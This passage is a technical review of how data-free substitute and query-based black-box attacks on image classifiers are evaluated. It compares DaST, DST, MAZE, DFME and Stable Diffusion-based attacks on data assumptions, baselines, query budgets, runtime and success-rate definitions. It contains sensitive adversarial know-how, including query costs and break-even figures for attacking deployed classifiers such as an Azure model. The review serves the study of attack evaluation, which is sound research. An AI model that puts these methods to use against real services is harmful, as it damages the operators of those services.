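| Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind | label | complete | 150 digits | none |
| DaST, DST, Zhang and colleagues' attack | label or probabilities | none | none | none |
| MAZE | probabilities | none | none | none |
| Latent Code Augmentation | label or probabilities | partial, through the generator | none | Stable Diffusion |
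| DaST's surrogate baseline | no queries | complete | none needed | classifier trained on the target's images |

Suya and colleagues classify every attack that needs no data as "no overlap". This puts DaST in the same category as attacks that train no model and search for each adversarial example by querying the target directly. Those attacks are fair baselines for a data-free substitute attack in terms of what the attacker knows, but papers on substitutes seldom cover them in much detail.

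### What "data-free" leaves out

Researchers use "data-free" in at least three senses. In DaST, Zhou and colleagues use it to mean training the substitute without real images. The DST paper, by Wang and colleagues, also requires that the attacker know nothing about the type of data or the number of classes. Latent Code Augmentation uses a looser definition that allows a generator pretrained on real images, as long as they weren't the target's training images.

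The taxonomy has no separate axis for the number of classes, but many attacks rely on knowing it. DaST's generator has a separate branch for every class, and the generator in *Delving into Data* takes a class label as part of its input. Zhang and colleagues draw random labels from the k classes and train their generator to produce images that the substitute assigns to those labels. DST's generator needs no labels. DST compares the distances between the target's outputs on a batch of images with the distances between the substitute's outputs, and trains on the mismatch.

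The stricter definition matters mainly for label-based attacks. With probability-based access, the attacker gets one number per class, so a single query reveals how many classes there are. With label-based access, the attacker learns of a class only when an image receives its label, and a poor generator may never produce images that get the rarer labels. Even in a label-based attack, though, the substitute needs one output per class, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would know that number. DST also differs from DaST in several other ways, so its higher scores don't show how much knowing the class count helps.

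The looser sense has bigger consequences. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage attack that replaces the usual generator with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns a text prompt into a picture. Its developers trained it on part of LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images.

1. The attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with the name of each class and sends every picture to the target twice, once clean and once with a little noise. Pictures on which the target's answer hardly changes go into a store of about ten per class. The reasoning is that a classifier reacts more steadily to images like those it was trained on.
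2. The attacker converts the stored pictures into Stable Diffusion's internal codes and alters the codes by rotating, cropping or mixing them. Stable Diffusion turns the altered codes into new pictures, and the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers to these.

Shao and colleagues call the attack data-free because Stable Diffusion was not trained or fine-tuned on the target's training data. But the first stage requires the names of all the classes, which is more than DaST needs and far more than DST allows. Stable Diffusion's own training data also included many photographs of the kinds of animals, vehicles and household objects in the CIFAR datasets.

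Their results let us estimate how much of the success comes from the generator alone. The target here is a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with probability-based access and BIM:

| Source of the substitute's training images | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 31.10% | 25.07% |
| DST | 33.96% | 24.57% |
| Stable Diffusion, class names only | 60.85% | 21.47% |
| Stable Diffusion, selected pictures | 65.51% | 25.24% |
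| Full Latent Code Augmentation | 97.59% | 50.46% |

In untargeted attacks, prompting Stable Diffusion with class names put the attack almost 27 points ahead of DST, and the paper's own techniques added another 37 points. In targeted attacks, the plain prompts gave no advantage over DaST or DST. However, DaST and DST changed the images more in the targeted attacks, with an average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of over 5, compared with about 3.2 for the Stable Diffusion versions. The targeted results may therefore understate the generator's contribution.

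A generator of this kind would probably help less against a classifier of private medical scans, since few such scans appear on the web with captions. Shao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 (ten classes of 96 × 96 photographs), which all show everyday things. The label "no real images, but a web-trained generator and the class names" would be more accurate than "data-free", and readers could tell from it which baselines are fair.

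### Measuring hidden priors

Published experiments often give the attacker knowledge that goes unstated. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 earlier attack techniques and finds that nearly all were tested with overlapping training data and class labels between the attacker's model and the target. Papernot and colleagues' attack is one of the few listed without shared training data, but its labels also overlap.

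To see what this is worth, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from Flickr and Google for the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. They picked 25 classes, ten of which the ImageNet targets didn't have, and trained surrogates on the scraped images. They then trained a network to produce noise patterns that fool several surrogates at once, and added the patterns to images shown to three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that had the target's training data and all 1,000 of its classes. The figures are the average drop in the targets' accuracy:

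| Surrogates attacked together | No shared data, about 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.89% | 57.80% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.13% | 67.50% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.11% | 71.93% |

The shared knowledge added 4 to 14 points. The attack kept most of its strength without it, so the threat from transfer is real but smaller than earlier papers reported.

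The experiment doesn't show which piece of knowledge mattered, because the data and the number of classes changed together. Other results suggest that the number of classes matters a good deal. With the first set of surrogates and no shared data, the accuracy drop rose from 33.63% with 2 classes to 40.33% with 14 and 53.89% with about 25. But each extra class also added roughly 1,000 training images, and with the last set of surrogates the drop was slightly larger for 14 classes (61.02%) than for 25. Even the "pure" attacker relied on ImageNet's class names, which Jalwana and colleagues used to search for images.

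These surrogates were not trained on the target's answers, so the numbers apply only indirectly to substitute-based attacks. In a more closely related experiment, Jalwana and colleagues took an image of one class and pushed it towards another with PGD, computed on their own adversarially trained network. They repeatedly halved the size of the change, querying the target each time, until they had two similar images on either side of its decision boundary. Training on the target's labels for such images raised the average fooling rate by 5.1% over the attack without queries. The comparison is rough because this experiment used two-class models instead of 1,000-class ones, but the 5.1% gain from querying the target is no larger than the gain from undeclared knowledge in two of the three rows above.

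Extra knowledge can also favour the baseline, as it did for the surrogate that Zhou and colleagues compared with DaST.

### Three families of baselines

Zhang and colleagues chose baselines from three groups of methods, which differ in what the attacker has and what the method is for.

The first group needs real images. It contains Knockoff, a method for copying classifiers, and JPBA, Papernot and colleagues' seed-based attack, which *Delving into Data* calls PBBA. The second group consists of two data-free attacks, DaST and Del. Del is apparently the method from *Delving into Data*. The third group is data-free model extraction, represented by DFME, which is designed to copy the target accurately. Suya and colleagues argue that copying only the target's weaknesses is easier, because adversarial examples seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible images.

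Using three groups of baselines makes it harder for a method to look strong by beating only one type. On CIFAR-10, with untargeted PGD and probability-based access, the two methods that use real images surprisingly scored well below DFME, which uses none (31.96% for JPBA and 30.35% for Knockoff, against 40.69% for DFME). Either real images are of little use to an attacker or these baselines used them poorly.

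DFME raises a different problem, because it works from the target's probabilities and half of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are label-based. Like MAZE, it estimates the target's gradient from small changes in the target's output. For a synthetic image x, a random direction u and a small step h, an estimate of this kind has the form

[d(T(x + hu), S(x + hu)) − d(T(x), S(x))] / h,

where d is the disagreement between the target T and the substitute S. If T returns probabilities, they shift slightly when x does, and the estimate picks this up. If T returns a label, the label almost always stays the same. The formula then measures only how S changed, which the attacker could have computed from S without any query. In the rare cases where the label flips, dividing the jump by a tiny h gives an enormous value.

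DFME can't run on labels without being redesigned. Zhang and colleagues redesigned it themselves and describe their version in one sentence, as an extension "based on the framework of DaST". DaST takes the generator's gradients from the substitute. If their version does too, it lacks the step that distinguishes DFME from DaST, and the score reported for DFME is for a method that DFME's inventors never proposed.

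DFME, the strongest baseline, scored 90.36% from probabilities but 70.85% from labels on MNIST with untargeted BIM, after 10 million queries. Zhang and colleagues' own attack scored 97.46% and 95.91%. Their lead was 7 points with probabilities, the setting DFME was built for, and 25 points with labels, the setting they adapted it to. Part of the difference must come from labels carrying less information, and the rest, if any, comes from the adaptation.

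DaST offers a check, because Zhou and colleagues designed it for both probability and label access. Its score fell from 58.55% to 38.58% in the same test, a loss of 20 points, about the same as DFME's. This suggests that the adaptation didn't handicap DFME unduly. But the losses are strangely uniform across DaST, Del and DFME, two datasets and three white-box attacks. All 18 differences between probability-based and label-based scores lie between 19.0 and 21.2 points. Methods this different would normally lose different amounts, and Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the uniformity, so the check deserves only modest weight.

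Other papers handle the same difficulty differently. In the DST paper, Wang and colleagues give MAZE a label-based score of 93.18% on the Azure model but don't explain how they adapted it. Shao and colleagues leave MAZE's label-based entries blank. Readers learn less from a blank, but it gives them no reason to blame Kariyappa and colleagues for a failure that isn't theirs. Researchers who adapt a rival attack could first confirm that their copy of the original reproduces its published score, then give the new version its own name and publish its code.

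### How the substitute's architecture sets a baseline's score

A method that nobody has altered can still get a poor score if the researchers train it with an unsuitable substitute. DaST's own tests showed very different results for three architectures. Wang and colleagues extended the comparison in the DST paper, where they ran three rivals with five architectures each. These are the untargeted results on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18, with probability-based access and PGD:

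| Substitute | DaST | MAZE | *Delving into Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.48% | 36.88% | 36.02% |
| VGG-19 | 45.83% | 29.42% | 52.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 34.87% | 38.47% | 47.21% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.36% | 52.99% | 50.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.20% | 50.35% | 49.46% |

DST scored 54.93%, which is 31 points above DaST with a VGG-16 substitute but less than 6 points above DaST with a ResNet-34. The choice of substitute also changes how the rivals rank. DaST beats MAZE by 16 points with a VGG-19 but loses to it with each of the other four architectures. No architecture is best for all three methods, so requiring them all to use the same substitute would still favour at least one of them.

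Giving the substitute the same architecture as the target didn't help here. The target was a ResNet-18, but the ResNet-18 substitute was the second worst for both DaST and the *Delving into Data* method. Papernot and colleagues, however, got their best result on MNIST with a matching architecture.

Wang and colleagues also compared DST with each rival's best architecture. Their main comparison uses ResNet-34 for every method, which is the best choice for DaST and MAZE on CIFAR-10, so it didn't put those two methods at a disadvantage there. DST leads the best rival with its best architecture by 2 to 4 points in the untargeted tests, but in the targeted tests it leads by only 0.99 points on MNIST, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100. Picking the best of five scores after the fact slightly overstates the rivals' performance, because it also selects for lucky runs. Still, half a point is a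 very small lead when the paper doesn't report how much its ten runs varied.

The more convincing argument for DST is that the attacker doesn't have to choose a substitute architecture. With DST's layer skipping, four base networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 scored between 53.57% and 56.24% against the same target. Without it, they scored between 43.09% and 50.12%, and the ResNet-34 version (46.29%) scored below DaST with the same network. DST's small lead over well-chosen rivals therefore understates its benefit to an attacker who can't train five substitutes.

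*Delving into Data* reached a different conclusion about architecture. Wang and colleagues tried six substitutes against a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and judged that the choice may not have a huge impact. Scores ran from 39.78% with AlexNet to 49.28% with ResNet-18, a narrower range than DST found for the same method, though the targets differ. The range is still nearly as large as the method's lead over DaST in the main comparison on this target, where the method scored 42.31% with a VGG-13 substitute and DaST scored 32.45%. Swapping the VGG-13 for a ResNet-18 would have added another 7 points, and a similar swap might have helped DaST as much.

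A fair procedure would give every method the same list of architectures and the same number of trial runs, and choose among the architectures using a target excluded from the final scores. Otherwise the new method has the advantage of months of tuning by its inventors, while the baselines run with their default settings.

### Real images that lose to synthetic ones

The strangest baseline in this literature also comes from *Delving into Data*. Wang and colleagues trained a substitute on the target's answers to its own training images. This attacker has complete overlap and plenty of data, the best position on both data axes, and ought to be hard to beat. These are the untargeted results on MNIST against AlexNet, with probability-based access:

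| Method | Data used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain substitute training | the target's training images | 41.36% |
| Plain substitute training | ImageNet photographs | 44.78% |
| Papernot and colleagues' attack | real images as seeds | 52.53% |
| DaST | none | 58.86% |
| Knockoff | real images | 59.21% |
| *Delving into Data* | none | 66.31% |

The target's own training images performed worst, below even photographs of unrelated objects. They did worse than DaST against all nine targets in the untargeted comparison, so a single unlucky run can't explain the result.

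Wang and colleagues attribute this to the real images being too few and too similar. They argue that a substitute trained on such images may classify digits well, but that the images leave large parts of the target's decision boundary unexplored. A generator keeps producing new images, and their own method adds adversarial examples that lie near the boundary. Their explanation is plausible and fits the finding that a substitute can be accurate without producing successful attacks. It would also explain why the ImageNet photographs, which are more varied, did better than the digits.

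The other possible explanation is that the baseline was weak. Knockoff also uses real images and scored 18 points higher, slightly above DaST. So an attacker can score well with real images, and much depends on how the attacker uses them. The success of Papernot and colleagues' attack fits both explanations, because the attack starts from real images and then adds synthetic variations of them.

Two other papers make the weak-baseline account more likely. Zhou and colleagues' pre-trained surrogate was trained on the target's training images without using the target's outputs, and under PGD on CIFAR-10 it beat DaST's probability-based substitute. A substitute trained on the same images plus the target's outputs shouldn't do worse than that surrogate. Shao and colleagues also trained substitutes on the full real datasets, and Latent Code Augmentation overtook them only at larger query budgets.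 Much like Wang and colleagues, they explain this by noting that each CIFAR dataset has just 50,000 training images, while a generator can keep producing more. On this evidence, the limited supply of real images does eventually hold an attacker back, but it doesn't make them do worse from the start than an attacker with no real images.

The real-data rows differ from the winning method in the source of the images, their number and the use of adversarial examples. At least the adversarial examples affect the result, since removing them lowered the method's score from 66.31% to 62.82%. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers could augment the real images with random crops, rotations and noise, add adversarial examples of them as *Delving into Data* does for its synthetic images, and train for as many queries as the generator uses. If the synthetic images still gave a higher score,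 their variety would be the likely reason.

Suya and colleagues make a similar recommendation for black-box attacks in general. They say researchers should compare methods that assume plenty of data with baselines designed for little data, and vice versa, and show how scores change as the amount of data grows. They found such tests lacking in the literature.

### Giving the baseline the same help

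Suya and colleagues also show that a ranking can stop holding once the baseline gets the same knowledge as the new method. Their example is ODS-RGF, which estimates the target's gradient by querying it for each image, using four pre-trained surrogates to choose promising directions to test. The original evaluation compared it with the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. The Square Attack uses no surrogates, so ODS-RGF had an advantage unrelated to how well it queries.

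Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the most obvious way. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target. It runs the Square Attack only for the images on which this fails. The experimental set-up was that of the original paper:

| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Attack success rate | Average queries |
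|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had nearly halved the number of queries. The improved baseline needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded slightly more often. Suya and others had published a similar combination before ODS-RGF appeared, so this comparison was already possible, and it would have reversed the ODS-RGF paper's main claim.

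A second experiment shows why baselines should include attacks that know less than the new method. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a target that returns only its top label and the confidence in it. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for top-k answers. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat both most of the time. An attack may not make good use of extra information, so a method that receives more should also be compared with the best methods that receive less. For substitute-based attacks, this means running a label-based version alongside every probability-based one. Labels worked better than probabilities in DaST's results on the Azure model, so the probability-based version can't be assumed to win.

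For Latent Code Augmentation, a baseline equivalent to Hybrid-Square would let competing attacks use Stable Diffusion too. DST could train its substitute on pictures generated from class names before switching to its own generator, and Zhang and colleagues' attack could do the same. Shao and colleagues' test with plain class names provides part of this comparison. Even this crude use of Stable Diffusion beats both DaST and DST in untargeted attacks, but the test doesn't show how much of the remaining 37-point gap a better competing attack could close with the same pictures.

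## Counting queries and computing time

Attackers also differ in how many queries they can make and how much computing time they can use. Each query to a commercial target may cost money and raises the risk that the operator notices, and every attack takes computing time. Papers on substitute-based attacks usually state a query count. Whether that count is high depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

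### Paying once or paying for every image

A substitute-based attack queries the target model only while training the substitute, no matter how many images it attacks afterwards. A query-based attack trains no model and starts again with each image, so its total number of queries grows with the number of images.

Suppose that training the substitute takes Q_train queries and that the query-based attack needs q queries per image on average. For N images, the first costs Q_train and the second costs N · q. The costs are equal at

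N* = Q_train / q.

With fewer than N* images the query-based attack is cheaper, and with more than N* the substitute is.

In the DST paper, Wang and colleagues give the numbers needed for this calculation on the Azure example model. One of their query-based baselines, the Boundary Attack, needs only labels. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. It took 702 queries per image, with a success rate of 99.32% and an average distance of 3.94 from the original.

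| Substitute-based attack | Attack success rate | Average distance | Training queries | Break-even with the Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 95.02% | 3.80 | 9 million | about 12,800 images |
| *Delving into Data* | 93.29% | 3.88 | 15 million | about 21,400 images |
| DaST | 92.48% | 3.79 | 20 million | about 28,500 images |
| MAZE | 93.95% | 3.90 | 30 million | about 42,700 images |

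The MNIST test set has only 10,000 images, and the Azure model classifies about 9,200 of them correctly. The Boundary Attack would need about 6.5 million queries to attack all of those, so none of these substitutes would have saved queries on the benchmark's own test set. DST saves queries only for an attacker with more images than that.

The break-even number is useful only if the two attacks achieve similar results. Here the results are close, with the Boundary Attack fooling the target slightly more often but changing the images slightly more. The other query-based baseline, a greedy local search called GLS, needed only 311 queries per image, which puts its break-even with DST at about 28,900 images. But GLS fooled the target just 53.28% of the time, so an attacker who needs most images to work can't choose it for its low query count alone.

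Distance matters because the Boundary Attack starts with an image that already fools the classifier and uses its queries to bring that image closer to the original. Its query count therefore depends on when the researchers stop it. Zhou and colleagues ran it against the same kind of Azure model and reported an average of 671 queries at a distance of 4.69. A stricter distance limit would raise q and lower the break-even number.

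A more general comparison doesn't need matching success rates. Give both attackers the same total budget B and the same N images. The substitute-based attacker can spend all of B on training, while the query-based attacker has B/N queries for each image. The question is then which is larger,

ASR_sub(B) or ASR_query(B/N),

at the same perturbation bound. With 9 million queries and 1,000 images, the query-based attacker has 9,000 queries per image, far more than the 702 above. With 100,000 images there are only 90 for each, and the Boundary Attack would probably have to stop while its images still looked badly distorted.

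Better attacks of either kind would change the break-even point. GLS and the Boundary Attack date from 2016 and 2017, and Zhou and colleagues already cite later methods that need fewer queries, which would lower q and raise N*. Zhang and colleagues, however, needed only 9,200 queries to reach 100% on their copy of the Azure model, fewer than 14 images would take at 702 queries each. They don't report an average distance, but if they kept to their MNIST bound of 32/255 per pixel, no image can have changed by more than √784 × 32/255 ≈ 3.5, which is less than any distance in the table.

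The formula also does not account for when the queries are sent or what they look like. A substitute-based attacker sends all the training queries before fooling the target even once. At ten queries per second, DST's 9 million would take more than ten days, and if the operator replaced the model in the meantime, the attacker might have to start again. Zhou and colleagues argue that the training queries are harder to trace because every image is different, whereas a query-based attack sends hundreds of near-copies of one picture. This variety helps the attacker if the operator looks for near-copies, but helps less if the operator only counts queries.

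### Two million queries or twenty million

Published query counts need checking before they are used to calculate ratios. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that DaST needed 2 million queries to attack the Azure model, while Wang and colleagues give 20 million. Both numbers come from the DaST paper, in which Zhou and colleagues report that the success rate levelled off after 2 million queries with probability-based access and after 20 million with label-based access. They also write, without naming the type of access, that DaST used 20 million queries, which probably explains the confusion.

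Zhang and colleagues use both figures for DaST's budget, 2 million and, in their section on Azure, 20 million. They say they needed only 0.46% of that budget, which is 9,200 divided by 2 million, so the claim holds for probabilities. For labels, the share would be 0.046%.

The mix-up may matter more for DST. Wang and colleagues list 20 million queries next to a DaST score of 92.48%, but elsewhere they give 92.48% as DaST's probability-based result. If the right count is 2 million, DaST used less than a quarter of DST's queries, scored 2.5 points lower and broke even at about 2,800 images. DST would then not be the attack with the fewest training queries, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim. However, they ran DaST with a ResNet-34 substitute instead of Zhou and colleagues' five-layer network, and their version may have used 20 million. It is also unclear which attack produced the scores,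 because the query comparison attributes them to BIM while the main Azure results give the same four numbers for PGD.

### How the budget affects the ranking

Many papers avoid this problem by giving every attack the same budget. Zhang and colleagues allow 20,000 queries on MNIST, then repeat the test with 10 million for the data-free baselines. These are the untargeted PGD results with probability-based access:

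| Attack | 20,000 queries | 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| JPBA | 21.98% | – |
| Knockoff | 23.34% | – |
| Del | 25.28% | 56.92% |
| DaST | 29.14% | 55.89% |
| DFME | 66.32% | 75.88% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 80.76% | 80.76% (with 10,000) |

At 20,000 queries, the new attack beats DaST by almost 52 points and DFME by 14. When the baselines get 10 million queries, those leads shrink to 25 and 5 points. DaST and Del also swap ranks, but their scores are close enough that this may be chance. The new attack still comes first with a thousandth of the baselines' queries, which is stronger evidence for the attack than its larger lead at 20,000.

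The new attack's score is the same at 10,000 queries as at 20,000, and so are its FGSM and BIM scores. On Fashion-MNIST, the tables for the two budgets contain almost exactly the same six numbers, but with the label-based and probability-based results swapped. Two separately trained substitutes are unlikely to agree to two decimal places so often, so the tables probably come from the same runs, and it isn't clear which budget those runs used.

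On CIFAR-10, the gap between DFME and the new attack depends heavily on the query budget. With 250,000 queries and untargeted BIM, DFME scored 42% to 43% and the new attack just over 99%. With 4 million queries, DFME reached 97.8%. (The paper's text gives 400 million, but its figure and percentages imply 4 million.) The new attack reached 98.0% with 60,000. DFME works on CIFAR-10, but it needs about 67 times as many queries as the new attack to reach a similar score, so the results at 250,000 queries alone would wrongly suggest that it fails.

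Judging a method built for millions of queries after only 20,000 is fair if the question is which method suits an attacker who can afford no more. Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial services often charge per query, and such an attacker has no use for a method that starts working at a million. The comparison doesn't show that methods built for millions of queries learn less from the target in the long run. Twenty thousand queries are 1% of what DaST needed on the Azure model even with probabilities, and its generator has barely begun to train by then. DFME also has to use some of its queries to estimate the target's gradient, and a limit of 20,000 leaves little time for that to help.

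Settings chosen for a large query budget can further disadvantage a method tested at a small one. A learning rate that falls slowly over millions of queries will still be near its starting value after 20,000, and the method might do better with a faster schedule. Researchers who test at a small budget should therefore retune the baselines for that budget.

Plotting success rate against Q would let readers look up each attack's success rate at the budget they care about, see where two curves cross, and find how many queries each attack needs to reach, say, 90%. That query count is still useful for comparing attacks when their success rates are all close to 100%. The budgets could increase by factors of ten from 10,000 to 10 million, with a separate run for each, because a snapshot from a long run has the wrong learning-rate schedule for a short one.

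The curves are comparable only if every input sent to the target is counted. Zhang and colleagues' own method includes a loss that compares the target's and the substitute's outputs on adversarial versions of the synthetic images, and they note that this requires querying the target again. Yet they report 256 queries per epoch, the same as their batch size. Either the count omits the extra queries or the batches were smaller than stated.

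### Queries to someone else's model

An attacker can also save queries to the target by using another service. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* takes this approach furthest. Its attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name and collects 200,000 pictures per dataset. The substitute first trains on these pictures with the class names as labels, which requires no queries to the target. The attacker then sends some of the pictures to the target, once each, and trains the substitute further on the outputs.

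On CIFAR-10, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate before the first query. As the budget grew from 10,000 to 200,000 queries, its accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%, but the success rate of untargeted BIM rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. The attack would therefore look moderately good in a benchmark that allowed 10,000 queries and nearly perfect in one that allowed 200,000.

The researchers don't say which type of access this experiment used. In their main comparison, at 150,000 queries, the figure is 70.79% when the attacker sees only labels and 98.68% when the attacker sees probabilities. The end of the curve fits the second figure, so the curve probably shows the results for an attacker who sees probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels may gain much less from extra queries.

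In some of the paper's experiments, the attacker made so few queries that the substitute can hardly have learned anything from the target. On ImageSquawk, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attacker made 30 queries, or three per class, and got a substitute with up to 73.64% accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from the generated pictures and their class names. When the researchers left out the initial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy at 5,000 queries fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. The attack therefore needs few queries partly because the attacker has extra knowledge, and it is closer to an attack with a pre-trained surrogate than to DaST.

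The query count also leaves out the 200,000 requests to the image generator. Each image took 50 denoising steps, so one dataset required 10 million steps. These requests don't alert the target's operator, which may be the attacker's main concern, but they cost money or take computing time. A complete account would list them separately.

The paper's headline comparison also favors the baselines less than it seems to. The researchers gave rival methods 100 times as many queries as their own and still got more accurate substitutes, by 32.3 points on CIFAR-10. But their own method used 5,000 queries, so the rivals had 500,000, and one of those rivals, DisGUIDE, uses at least 4 million on that dataset, according to Suya and colleagues. The test shows that the new method is better on a small budget, but it doesn't compare the methods at the budget DisGUIDE was built for.

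### Knowing when to stop training

The calculations so far assume that the attacker stops training at the right moment. Researchers can do this because they have test images. DaST's published algorithm ends training when the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate stop increasing, or after a set number of rounds. Measuring accuracy or attack success on real images requires data that a data-free attacker lacks, and measuring attack success also requires queries that papers rarely include in the budget.

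Nguyen and colleagues found swings in accuracy of almost 23 points on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who stops training at a bad moment can end up with much lower accuracy. Their own method, MetaDFME, trains more steadily, which helps an attacker even if the best accuracy stays the same. Reporting each method's best score hides this benefit because it assumes that the attacker always stops at the best moment. Scores at budgets fixed in advance, averaged over several runs, would reflect the risk of stopping at a bad one.

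More training can also reduce attack success while accuracy is still improving. In the diffusion-based experiments, the researchers saved the substitute every five epochs during its initial training on generated pictures. Its attack success rate rose quickly over the first five epochs, then slowly declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers advise stopping early if the aim is to fool the target. Across query budgets, however, accuracy and success rose together, so accuracy can't serve as a general signal for when to stop.

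An attacker without real images could set aside some synthetic ones, use the substitute to turn them into adversarial examples, and measure how often these fool the target. With a thousand queries, the standard error of this estimate would be at most 1.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' attack already collects much of this information through its second query per image. However, synthetic images may be easier or harder to attack than real ones, so the estimate might only show whether the substitute is getting better or worse. Benchmarks could test this method with little extra work by reporting both the checkpoint with the highest estimated success rate and the one that performs best on real images.

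### Equal runtime instead of equal iterations

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs a white-box attack on it, which takes time but no queries. Researchers usually try to equalise this time by giving each attack the same number of iterations. Suya and colleagues argue against this measure because an attacker wants as many successes as possible within the time available and has no reason to stop after ten iterations. Counting iterations also ignores how long each one takes, which favours attacks that do more work per iteration.

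Suya and colleagues tested this on attacks that use pre-trained surrogates. All 11 attacks are variants of BIM (which they call I-FGSM) that alter the image or smooth the gradient to improve transfer. The attacker computes gradients on four surrogates together, DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and may change each pixel by up to 16/255. The targets include DenseNet-201. The test set is 100 ImageNet images that all the targets classify correctly. They ran the targeted attacks twice, once for 100 iterations and once for 30 minutes per batch of five images, and measured the success rate on the target after every iteration.

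The ranking depended on whether the attacks' results were plotted against iterations or computing time. Plotted against iterations, SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image, was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM completes nearly twice as many iterations in the same time, so it was ahead when plotted against time. MIDI-FGSM's lead over Admix-FGSM, which mixes in parts of other images, was also small by iterations but much larger by time.

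The usual cut-off of 40 iterations for targeted attacks made some methods look far worse than they are, because they were still improving when others were near their limit. MIDI-FGSM had a success rate below 20% at that point but approached 80% when it ran for longer, and even this longer run took less time than 40 iterations of Admix-FGSM. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, improved from about 75% to about 85% with more iterations.

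Running an attack for more steps does not always help, however, and the attacker can't tell from the surrogates when to stop. Against DenseNet-201, stopping as soon as the image fooled the surrogates would have been too early. The examples fooled the surrogates almost 100% of the time very early, while success on the target was still low and kept rising for a long time. The extra steps make the surrogates more confident in the wrong class, which presumably pushes the image far enough past their decision boundaries to cross the target's as well.

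Waiting for the surrogates' loss to settle doesn't work reliably either. In the targeted test, the loss was still falling slightly when success on the target levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, so waiting would only have wasted some time. In an untargeted test on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success on the target peaked at about ten iterations, while the loss kept improving for the attacker until the end of the run. An attacker who waited for it to settle would have ended up with worse examples. Suya and colleagues recommend that researchers, who can see the target's outputs, run attacks until success on the target stops improving. They leave open how an attacker who can't see those outputs should decide when to stop.

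The curves might look different for a trained substitute, but the crafting step is the same, and papers on substitutes also use fixed settings for BIM and PGD. A closer copy of the target might make it easier to decide when to stop, because images that fool the substitute should then fool the target sooner. Plotting success against iterations for a weak and a strong substitute would test this with almost no extra computation.

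Comparing query-based attacks by computing time instead of query count can also reverse their ranking. Suya and colleagues compared two label-based attacks on Inception-v3: BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model of the image's surroundings to choose each query, and RayS, which uses a simple search. BayesOpt succeeded more often for a given small number of queries, but RayS did much better for a given amount of computing time. The choice of attack therefore depends on which resource is scarce. Queries are probably the scarce resource when a service charges for each one, but if the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, queries are free and only time matters.

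Runtime depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on one machine with a single type of graphics card, so their own comparison is sound, but others can't add a new attack to the plot without rerunning everything. Counts of gradient computations would be easier to compare between laboratories. They would reflect the extra work of averaging several gradients in each iteration, but not slow image processing, so a paper could report them next to the runtime.

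The runtime of a substitute-based attack, like its queries, splits into training, which happens once, and crafting, which is repeated for every image. Few papers report either time. The diffusion researchers report about 45 minutes on one Nvidia A40 card for the attack with 150,000 queries. Wang and colleagues report using a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, but not how long DST trained on it.

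## Computing the attack success rate and combining it over datasets

Once an attack has used up its queries and computing time, researchers send its altered images to the target model and count how many fool it. They divide this count by a number of images, which varies between papers, to get the attack success rate. Papers also differ in how far the attack may change an image, how often they repeat the test and how they combine the results from several datasets into one overall result.

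### Which images to divide by

Most papers on data-free attacks follow a rule that Zhou and colleagues set out for DaST. In an untargeted attack, they alter only images that the target classifies correctly. In a targeted attack, they alter only images that the target doesn't already assign to the chosen wrong class. The rate is n/m, where m is the number of adversarial examples and n is the number that fool the target. If T(x) is the target's predicted class, y the true class, t the chosen wrong class and x′ the altered image, the rule amounts to

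untargeted ASR = #{T(x) = y and T(x′) ≠ y} / #{T(x) = y}

targeted ASR = #{T(x) ≠ t and T(x′) = t} / #{T(x) ≠ t},

where # counts the test images that meet the condition. *Delving into Data*, the DST paper, Zhang and colleagues and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* all repeat these exclusions, in places almost word for word.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the same kind of denominator to separate the failures that the attack causes from the mistakes the model was making anyway.

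The attack success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the target correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. After the attack, it misclassifies 450 of those 900 and still misclassifies the other 100. The substitute misclassifies 600 of the 900 altered images, and 420 of those 600 also fool the target.

| Images in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those the target classified correctly | 450 / 900 | 50% |
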